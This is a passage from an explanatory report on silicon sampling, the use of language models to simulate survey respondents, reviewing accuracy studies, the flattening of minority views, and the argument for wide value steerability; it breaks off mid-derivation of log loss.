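# Simulating Human Subpopulations with Language Models, and the Case for Wide Value Steerability

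## What is silicon sampling, and what does it ask of a model?

In silicon sampling, a researcher has a language model answer survey questions as many different people, each described in the prompt, and treats the answers as a sample. To find out what a country's voters think of a new tax, for example, the researcher writes a short description of each of several thousand voters, gives the model one description at a time with the question, and counts the replies. The name and the method come from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020.

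The practice has spread well beyond political science. Typical uses are estimating how opinion divides, testing how hard-to-recruit groups react, and piloting a questionnaire before it goes to real people (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*). Other researchers have used it in psychological experiments, behavioural economics and market research, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) applies it to a national survey of Singaporeans. According to the Pew Research Center, some companies now use AI to estimate public opinion instead of asking people. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) is sceptical of the "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers" working on it.

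Much of the appeal of silicon sampling comes from the problems with ordinary polling. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) reports that response rates to telephone surveys now routinely fall below 10% even in the best American studies. Polls also often include too few people from the subpopulations many researchers want to study, meaning parts of the population picked out by traits such as age or race. Dividing a poll of 1,000 people by two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups and four regions gives 160 cells with about six people in each, too few to say anything about any of them. People tried to simulate subpopulations before language models existed. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign used a "People Machine" that pooled old polls, sorted the electorate into 480 voter types (such as Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower-income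 women) and estimated how each type would react if Kennedy, say, took a stronger line on civil rights.

Researchers disagree about how well the modern version works. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Real populations also include people whose views are rare, extreme or hateful, and a faithful sample has to include them. Silicon sampling is therefore a reason to build models that people can move across a wide range of values, well beyond the opinions a company would want its own assistant to express.

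### From predicting words to answering as a person

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). After "Can you come", the word "home" gets a high probability and "bananas" a very low one, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". To produce a text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. At low values of a setting called temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely tokens, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often.

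Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust its billions of numerical parameters until its predictions fit a vast collection of text, most of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the same manner, whether it is a sermon or a rant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions and good responses. They often use human ratings as well. People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that would be rated highly. The result of post-training is called an aligned model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) found that the effects of post-training on the opinions a model can simulate vary dramatically from one model family to another.

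Users control the finished model mainly through the prompt, the text that comes before the model's output. A persona prompt tells the model whom to answer as. It can be a one-word label ("Republican"), a list of traits, or a life story of many pages, usually called a backstory. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers.

Value steerability is how easily and how faithfully a model can be made to express a specified set of values or opinions. Ease and fidelity are separate, since a model might easily adopt any persona but portray all of them badly. The reachable range is the set of positions a model can be made to express by a given means. It can be wider for someone who can retrain the model than for someone who can only prompt it, because further training on suitable text may bring out positions that no prompt does.

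In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined two related abilities that silicon sampling draws on. A model has steerable pluralism if its responses faithfully reflect the perspective a user specifies. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that steerable pluralism requires more than a change in the output, because a model can react to a demographic label by falling back on a stereotype.

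Fringe views and extreme views both strain these abilities, and the two are easy to confuse. A fringe view is one that few people in the population hold, while an extreme view lies at either end of a scale, however many people hold it. One of the surveys that Argyle and colleagues used has a question about how it feels to see the American flag flying, with seven options from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". "Extremely good" is an extreme answer but a common one; it appears in five of the six sample backstories that they print. A view can also be fringe without being extreme. If a planned motorway has split a town into passionate supporters and passionate opponents, the one resident who does not mind either way holds a fringe view at the exact middle of the scale. Many of the views that cause problems later in this report are both fringe and extreme, such as the belief that the state should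 expel an ethnic minority, in a country where few people believe it.

The distinction between fringe and extreme views matters because they test different abilities. A model should produce a fringe view rarely, but not never, and from the right simulated people. To express extreme views, it must also be able to give answers at the end of the scale.

### The procedure, step by step

The researcher starts with survey data about real people. Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. They recorded up to ten facts about each respondent: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discusses politics with family and friends, feelings about the flag, and state of residence.

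To create each backstory, a template turned the facts about a respondent into short first-person sentences, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and joined them together. It left out the sentence for any question the respondent had skipped. One backstory describes a 29-year-old white man from Louisiana, a strong Republican who attends church, likes to discuss politics, is somewhat interested in it and feels extremely good when he sees the flag.

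The researcher then asks the question. With a base model, the researcher ends the backstory on an unfinished sentence, such as "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", and lets the model complete it. With recent chat models, the researcher instructs the model to adopt a persona and answer the same questions that the human respondents answered, as *Tastes without distinction* (2026) does with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Kumagae and Kaneko use a prompt containing an instruction, a persona, up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers, and the question with its options. Without the earlier answers, only the traits would connect a simulated person's answers to different questions. Kumagae and Kaneko also shuffle the order of the questions and traits, and of the options where these have no natural order, because models tend to favour certain answer labels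 whatever the question.

The simpler way to get the answer is to let the model write one and record it, usually several times per persona because the output varies from run to run. The other way is to use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Suppose that after the unfinished sentence the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.30, "Donald" 0.12, "Clinton" 0.10 and "Hillary" 0.08, and spreads the rest over words that name neither candidate. The researcher adds up the probabilities for each candidate, which gives 0.42 for Trump and 0.18 for Clinton, then drops the rest and rescales these two to sum to 1. The simulated voter then has a 70% chance of having voted for Trump. GPT-3's actual figures were 96% for the man from Louisiana and 10% for a 58-year-old Black churchgoer from New York who was a strong Democrat.

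The last step is to aggregate, and the arithmetic is a weighted sum:

p(answer) = Σ p(answer | backstory) × p(backstory), summed over all backstories

The model supplies the first factor, which is how likely a person with that backstory is to give the answer. The second factor is the share of the population that the backstory describes, which the researcher takes from a census or a representative survey. If each backstory comes from one respondent in a representative survey, all the shares are equal and the sum is a plain average. To study one subpopulation, the researcher keeps only its members and rescales their shares to sum to 1.

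The researcher doesn't let the model supply both factors because the model's implicit mix of speakers comes from its training text. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country, and the text stops at a fixed date. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults are under 40, and that the model gives personas under 40 a 70% chance of supporting some measure and older personas a 30% chance. With the census shares, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, so the measure lacks a majority. If younger people wrote 80% of the training text and the researcher asked the question without a persona, the answer would be closer to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Support rises from a minority to a comfortable majority only because the age mix changed, since the probabilities for each age group are the same in both calculations.

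The correction does not fix errors in the first factor, and a correct total can hide them. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups still arrives at 50% overall, which is correct for the population but off by 60 percentage points for each group. Using silicon sampling on subpopulations therefore requires evidence about the conditional answers themselves.

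### GPT-3 and the American voter

Argyle and colleagues set out to provide that evidence, and most later work starts from their studies. They proposed that a language model contains many slants, each belonging to some part of the population, and that a suitable backstory selects among them. Critics had long pointed out that models reproduce the prejudices in their training text, but had usually treated this as one overall slant. Argyle and colleagues call the property that makes selection by backstory possible algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in a range of human subpopulations.

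Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones (a "social science Turing test"). Readers should also be able to infer the main traits in the backstory from the response (backward continuity). The response should follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content (forward continuity). Across many responses, the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data (pattern correspondence). Argyle and colleagues set no numerical pass mark for these criteria and asked instead for repeated support across different data sources, measures and groups.

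In the first study, GPT-3 described political partisans. An earlier survey had asked Americans for four words that typically describe Republicans and four for Democrats, and the team used GPT-3 to simulate 2,107 of its respondents. When simulating a young, upper-class, strongly Republican white man, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. When simulating an extremely liberal Hispanic man, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. The team then hired 2,873 people to judge the 7,675 usable lists without knowing their source. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. They rated 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of the simulated ones as extreme. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33%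 expected from blind guessing, so the simulated lists reflected party clearly but less strongly than the human ones.

The second study simulated votes. The team built backstories from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 rounds of the ANES, took GPT-3's probabilities for the two main candidates, and counted any probability above one half as a vote for that candidate. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 election tested the model on events it could not have read about.

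| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, survey | Same vote, all respondents | Same vote, strong partisans | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

Argyle and colleagues found the correspondence between simulated and reported votes remarkable, and the correlations were high, at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years. But the simulation understated Biden's 2020 lead, which was almost 18 points among the survey's respondents and under 6 in the simulation.

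Most of the backstories also state the person's party, which made the task easier. Party was the most informative element, both when the team removed one element at a time and when it used one alone. Without party and ideology, the other eight elements together still predicted better than any one of those eight alone. Predictions for pure independents, for whom party gives no hint, were little better than a coin toss. The team attributes this to such people being conflicted, less interested in politics and hard for anyone to predict.

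A simulation can also agree closely with a survey while failing to predict a group's dissenters. Among liberals in 2016, GPT-3 and the survey agreed on 95% of votes, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25. Argyle and colleagues discuss a similar gap for strong Democrats and attribute it to almost all of them voting the same way, which makes such statistics unreliable. That explanation is fair, but when a group's votes vary so little, a simulation could give every liberal a vote for Clinton, score very well on agreement, and miss every liberal who voted for Trump.

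For the third study, the team wrote mock interviews using twelve questions from the 2016 survey, on topics such as race, education, religion, party and the flag. They filled in a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had GPT-3 produce the twelfth, varying which answer was missing until they had more than 50,000 prompts. They then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. On average, the human and simulated values differed by 0.026. Pairs that were strongly or weakly associated among the human respondents were similarly associated in the simulation.

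These three studies are good evidence that a base model can reproduce the broad patterns of American political opinion from a few sentences of description. The evidence covers one country and mostly one model. The studies also kept to mainstream subjects, namely the two large parties, their candidates, churchgoing and the flag. They barely test whether a model can answer faithfully as someone whose views most Americans have never held.

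### The argument for a wide range

That question is central to the case for value steerability. The case has four premises:

1. Research that simulates human populations is valuable.
2. Such research needs faithful simulation of everyone in the population, including people with fringe and extreme views.
3. A model can simulate those people faithfully only if its reachable range is wide.
4. The benefit of a wide range outweighs the misuse that it would allow.

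If all four hold, developers have good reason to build models that can be steered across a wide range of values. A critic can reject any of the four, and each would be a quite different kind of disagreement.

The value of the research depends on what the simulation is for. Argyle and colleagues recommended simulation mainly as preparation for work with people, to try out question wordings, find promising relationships and plan an analysis before paying for human respondents. Their first study cost $29 in GPT-3 fees. Recht asks a more basic question, whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. An election forecaster doesn't need to talk to voters and can use any model that works. But a measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, and it is hard to see how a model's output could measure the current opinion of people no one has asked.

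Whether the research needs to simulate everyone depends partly on its aim. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the population, and 60% of its members hold a hateful view that nobody else shares. The view's national share is then 1.8%. A model that never expresses it will be off by less than two points for the country, an error many pollsters would accept, but by 60 points for the group. So researchers have little need for a model that expresses extreme views if they want a national total, but a very strong need if they want to understand the group, for instance how its members come to their view or what might change their minds.

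Fidelity more clearly depends on range, since a model that cannot produce an answer cannot produce it at the right rate. But a model that can produce the answer may still attribute it to the wrong people or caricature those who hold it, and then the wide range doesn't help research. The premise also leaves open how a model should be made to produce these positions. A researcher who can retrain a model in a laboratory may have all the range the work requires while the public version stays narrow.

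How to weigh benefit against misuse is the hardest question to settle with data. Argyle and colleagues warned at the outset that models with such fidelity could help people target human groups with misinformation, manipulation and fraud. A swindler could test a pitch on the same simulated group that a health agency uses to test a vaccination message. Sorensen and colleagues want models to be steerable to many perspectives, but they accept that developers may wish to exclude some, such as hate speech, and ask for steerability "within an acceptable range". They do not say where that range should end, and excluding hate speech could remove the people whom a researcher studying hate groups needs to simulate.

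## How closely do simulated samples match real ones today?

Researchers judge silicon samples by three standards. A sample has overall match if it gives each answer about as often as the whole population does. It has group match if the same is true within each subpopulation, so that simulated Black adults split on a question the way real Black adults do. It has respondent match if individual simulated people resemble real people. A digital twin should answer as its human counterpart does, and answers to different questions should correlate in the simulation as they do among real people.

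In recent tests, simulations often come close to the public's overall answer on familiar questions, but they match groups less well and predict individuals poorly. Research on subpopulations depends mostly on matching groups and individuals, so a good overall match is weak evidence that a simulation is suitable for that research.

### Why a correct total says little

Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the total even when a model doesn't swap two groups' views exactly, as it does in Wu and Bodhwani's example. Suppose 60% of one half of a country and 45% of the other half support a law, but a simulation estimates 95% and 20%. The simulation is off by 35 points for the first half and 25 for the second, yet its national estimate of 57.5% is only five points above the true 52.5%.

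Group match doesn't guarantee respondent match either. Suppose half of a group supports a new tax, and the same half supports the railway it would pay for. Half of the group then supports both. A simulation that gets both percentages right but generates each answer independently will find only a quarter of the group in favour of both, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This error doesn't matter to someone who only needs the two percentages, but it will mislead anyone who wants to know which beliefs go together.

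The standards can also conflict. Suppose 10% of a group holds some view and nothing in the personas reveals who they are. A simulation that gives everyone the majority's answer is correct for 90% of the individuals but leaves out the minority view. A second simulation that assigns the minority view to a random 10% reproduces the group's 90/10 split but is correct for only 82% of the individuals (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A researcher who chose between them on individual accuracy would pick the first.

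Accurate overall results don't guarantee accurate results for groups or individuals. If every simulated person answered exactly as the real one did, the group and overall results would also be right, but no simulation comes close to that.

### The population as a whole

Simulations do best on questions that pollsters ask often. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a digital-twin system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Results of approval polls are widely available online, so a model can estimate them well without being able to predict answers to new questions, for which researchers most need simulations.

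A larger simulated sample doesn't solve this. When Verasight went from 500 simulated people to 5,000, the error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the standard error of a percentage near 50% from about 2.2 points to 0.7. But simulated people all come from one model and share its mistakes, which don't average out. Using newer models, combining several models and adding live news didn't help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

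Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulations fail. One of its tests partly guards against a biased choice of questions. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited people from across polling and market research to submit questions, then asked 2,000 American adults and a matched synthetic sample to answer them. The simulation failed to reproduce the human response patterns on both political and non-political questions.

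Elections provide a check that pollsters don't control. As Recht points out, the count of ballots is a much more solid quantity than the percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today. The result of an upcoming election also can't be in a model's training data, but the results used in some earlier successful tests could have been. Verasight cites a simulation by Yu and colleagues (2024) that picked the winner of the 2020 presidential election and reproduced the state results with a correlation above 0.9. They ran it during the 2024 campaign, long after the 2020 results were public. State results also change little from one presidential election to the next, so copying the 2016 results would have produced a high correlation too.

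The 2026 midterms allowed synthetic survey data to be tested against results that did not exist when the data were generated. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared such data with polling averages from the same day in 14 Senate races. For the two-party margin (the gap between the Democrat and the Republican, leaving out other candidates), the synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages. This kind of error gives large misses more weight than a plain average does. Moving one point of the vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so the errors in vote share are roughly four points for the synthetic data and three for the polls.

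The polls were not especially accurate. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that they got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. A gap of 1.9 points over 14 races is modest evidence, because races held on the same day tend to share a national swing and so amount to fewer than 14 independent tests. Another year could also turn out differently. Still, the result counts against the idea that simulation has already overtaken polling.

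Some researchers check a synthetic sample by running it again to see whether the results hold. In *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break research blog, 2026), Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested this approach with a survey on plant-based meat alternatives. They ran it in three weekly waves, comparing human samples with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones. Repeating a synthetic sample can therefore show that a method is stable, but testing its accuracy still requires data from real people.

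### Groups

The Pew Research Center found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults when it tested digital twins against high-quality opinion polls. The resulting report, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026), separately covers timely and topical questions, how certain and how knowledgeable the twins appeared, and how the results changed with the AI model. Its chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the twins tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and portray some answers as nearly universal.

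When a simulation makes an answer look nearly universal, it creates a particular problem for anyone studying fringe views. If 85% of a real group gives an answer and 99% of the simulated group does, the 14-point error may look tolerable in a table of averages, but it cuts the share of dissenters from 15% to 1%. In a simulated sample of 200, a researcher studying why people dissent would have two dissenters to question instead of thirty.

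Verasight found the opposite error in THESEUS, which pulled every party's supporters towards an even split. It was off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but by only 6.6 for the whole population. The overall error can be smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy and the simulation gives 76% and 22%, it is 14 points too low for Democrats and 12 too high for Republicans. If the two groups are the same size, the simulated total is 49%, one point below the true 50%.

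*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) used persona prompts to test three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A researcher therefore needs answers from real people to correct the results, because no single rule, such as stretching every gap between groups by a fixed amount, would work.

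Ratto also compared the models with a baseline that gave every group the survey's average answer. The baseline was more accurate than the models' group-specific answers, even though it used no information about the groups.

The models may still contain information about how groups differ. Suppose 55% of one group and 65% of another agree with a statement, for an average of 60%. Predicting 60% for both groups is off by five points each time. A model that predicts 45% and 75% correctly identifies which group agrees more, but it is off by ten points each time. The average also has an advantage over a simulation because it is calculated from the human answers, so it isn't available for a new question that hasn't been surveyed.

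But one of the main reasons to simulate subpopulations is that ordinary polls contain too few of their members. A researcher may have a survey with only six respondents from a group and want to know what the group thinks. Ratto's result is a serious problem for this use of silicon sampling, because it suggests that the survey's overall average is usually a better guess than the model's answer for the group.

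Across all questions, the models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, they erased group differences in access to services and other lived experiences, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race relative to the survey data. An agency using such a simulation to find out who has trouble getting a service could conclude that everyone has about the same trouble. Ratto warns of significant harm if people use current models in this way to design policy or give advice on health and employment.

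### Individual people

Kumagae and Kaneko's *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* distinguishes overall match from respondent match. A set of simulated people can produce about the right percentages while the wrong people give each answer. Digital twins should be the best remedy, since each twin starts from a real person's record and researchers can compare the two directly.

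Peng, Gui and colleagues ran the largest such comparison of its time in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They used an existing panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included a pricing study and well-known experiments on biases in judgement. The team created each person's twin by putting their whole record, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They then invited the panel back for 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to luxury goods, and had the twins answer the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part. The team registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards.

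Peng and colleagues scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. The team also ran the tests with less information about each person, and with random answers.

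| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of about 75% is only slightly better than the 73% that a model reaches with no information about the person, and random answers reach 63%. Once the model had the demographic facts, the hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy. They did improve the correlation, but 0.197 is low, about the same as the correlation between people's height and their intelligence.

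Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only the demographics might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. Such twins may help a campaign identify who is more open to a policy, while hardly improving its estimate of whether a particular person would agree.

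The twins did not do well on averages either. Their average answer differed from the humans' by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error expected from asking ten people, although the studies simulated about 700 participants each on average.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions behind these results. The twins' answers varied too little, with less spread than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also relied on stereotypes. A twin given the full record answered more like a twin given only demographic facts than like the person it represented. On average, its answers were 13% of the scale away from the demographic twin's and 25% away from the person's. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because two outputs of the same model tend to resemble each other and real people answer somewhat erratically. But the difference is also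 consistent with the finding that the full record added little to accuracy.

The twins also tended to be more accurate for people with more education and income, which agrees with Ratto's results, and for people with moderate political views and religious attendance. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed to lean towards the acceptable answer. These results suggest that people with extreme views will be harder to simulate, both because they aren't moderate and because their opinions are often ones that most people would be embarrassed to express.

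The remaining distortions are in the content of the answers. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Their answers were also too rational and too well informed, and tended to be perfect on questions with a correct answer.

The twins' errors of judgement sometimes came from the research literature. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment that researchers have written about for two decades, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. Testing twins only on famous experiments can therefore make them look more human than they are.

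Peng and colleagues got their best overall result, a correlation of 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, although it is now an old model. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on the panel's data. Along with Verasight's experience with newer models, this suggests that general progress in AI does not automatically produce better simulated respondents.

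### Where simulations do better

Some of the low scores reflect how hard people are to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same personal records plus some participants' real answers to the question being predicted. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no answers to the new question, yet their correlation matched that of the conventional model trained on about 180 people's answers. This makes them useful to a researcher who wants a first idea of who will respond to something before paying for a survey. Their accuracy was lower, matching that of the conventional model trained on only about 75 people's answers.

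Earlier studies of digital twins reported much higher accuracy, partly because they used different measures. Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and these reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions again. In an early test on the panel that Peng and colleagues used, twins had a plain accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%. Dividing by human consistency is fair, since a twin can't be expected to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. But the early test didn't compare these twins with ones given only demographic facts, so we can't tell from it how much of the 88% came from knowing the individual.

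Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. This choice matters a great deal because some statements get more agreement than others from almost everyone. For example, almost everyone agrees more strongly that children should be safe than that opera needs more public money. A twin that gave the same answers for everyone would match this pattern well and so get a high correlation for each person, even though it couldn't tell one person from another.

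Simulations may still improve when the model has better information about the person. A later version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) applied Peng and colleagues' benchmarks to simulations built from people's own detailed accounts of themselves. Unlike Peng and colleagues' twins, these simulations agreed more with the participants, at 70–73%, than with the base model. Simulations built from a persona stereotyped strongly, and agreed with a demographics-only simulation 75% of the time. Peng and colleagues' twins may therefore have done poorly partly because the model was given a long list of test answers, which may reveal less about a person than that person's own account. But researchers must first find people and collect their accounts, which gives up much of the speed and low cost that made simulation attractive.

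Other favourable results come from faster methods and particular kinds of question. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, the study of a Singaporean national survey, found the fast approach better only under certain conditions. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared 189,696 synthetic profiles with a survey of a random sample of the public in Chile. Accuracy was above 0.90 on questions about trust, but results varied substantially across questions. The simulation matched people aged 45 to 59 best.

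How much the people being simulated agree with one another may explain much of this variation. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that persona prompting works better when people's judgements are fairly consistent than when they diverge. It proposes this as a reason for the mixed results in studies of the method, and examines the idea with surveys from the United States and Germany. GPT-3's simulated votes fit the same pattern, since they were far more accurate for strong partisans than for pure independents.

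High scores on such questions are useful to someone who needs the majority's answer. But a simulation can score high without including anyone who disagrees with the majority, as with the votes of liberals in 2016.

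## Why do minority views disappear inside a simulated group?

Flattening is the loss of disagreement within a simulated group. A flattened simulation may get the group's most common answer right, but it assigns that answer to too many members and the other answers to too few or none. For example, the Pew Research Center found near-universal answers among digital twins.

### How much disagreement goes missing

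Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, measured flattening in narrowly defined groups. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's name for the anonymous crowd whose views people adopt without reflection.) They took two questions from the 2020 ANES, on abortion law and on policy towards unauthorised immigrants, and sorted almost 6,500 respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. They gave each group's description to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answers with the group's real answers.

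In 40% of the groups, more than 95% of the real respondents gave the same answer on abortion. For GPT-4 and the largest Llama model, the figure was 80%. On immigration, it was 30% for the real respondents and close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. The smallest Llama model produced near-unanimous groups less often, but it was also the least accurate on abortion.

The comparison probably understates the problem. The real groups had about 16 respondents on average, many had far fewer, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous. Larger groups disagree much more. When Li and colleagues weighted the groups by population, only 59% of people gave their group's most common answer on immigration.

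The answers at risk of disappearing include those at both ends of the scale. About 12% of the respondents wanted to make all unauthorised immigrants felons and deport them, and 17% wanted to let them become citizens without penalties. The most common answer, chosen by 55%, was to allow citizenship under certain conditions. All four models matched the respondents' answers 55% of the time, about as often as a simulation that gave everyone the most common answer would.

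Li and colleagues also found that the results changed with how finely they divided the population. In a real survey, the answers of subgroups such as Black women and white women combine to give the answers of women overall, but in the simulations they did not. When the persona descriptions left out religion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the team added religion and combined the results, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. The immigration answers were more consistent, probably because the models gave almost everyone the same answer however detailed the description.

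*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) found a similar contradiction when models rated how harmful various claims could be to particular groups. The overall average rating has to lie between the average for men and the average for women, but the models often placed it outside that range. Mistral-Large did so on all four divisive topics, with each of the four wordings the team used.

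Earlier work had shown how the missing variety affects statistical analysis. In *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. The simulated respondents rated groups such as Muslims, immigrants and conservatives on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The overall averages looked reasonable, but the ratings varied only 40% as much as real ones.

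Political scientists often use regression on such ratings to estimate how each trait, such as age or income, relates to people's feelings when the other traits are held constant. Almost half (48%) of these estimates differed significantly between the simulated and real data, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A researcher with only the simulated data might report that older people feel warmer towards some group when they actually feel colder.

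The narrow spread of simulated answers also makes a study seem to need fewer people than it does. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a survey would need to detect a change since 2012 in how much more warmly partisans feel towards their own side than the other. The estimate was 33 using the simulated data but roughly 300 using the real data, because real answers vary about twice as much and the real change was smaller.

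Flattening persists in models newer than those in these studies. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* found that simulated Singaporeans' answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, had on average less than a quarter of the real spread. The spread was widest for homosexuality, at up to 70% of the real figure, and the study suggests that the models treat this as the one moral question on which Singaporeans openly divide. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which had human data or published findings to compare with. All 14 checked the averages, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found it too narrow.

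### Does training reward the commonest answer?

Wu and colleagues attribute flattening to how developers train language models, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) did earlier in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. Pre-training raises the probability of text that people wrote, so on this argument it favours common views and suppresses rare ones.

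Li and colleagues express this mathematically. Suppose that a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and that the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ. The chance that the model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is Σ pᵢqᵢ. This is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, as in the earlier example of a group split 90 to 10.

The proof is correct, but pre-training doesn't use this score. It uses log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model had assigned to that token. The loss is zero if q was 1, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. If we treat each opinion as a single token, the average loss for the group is:

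L(q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

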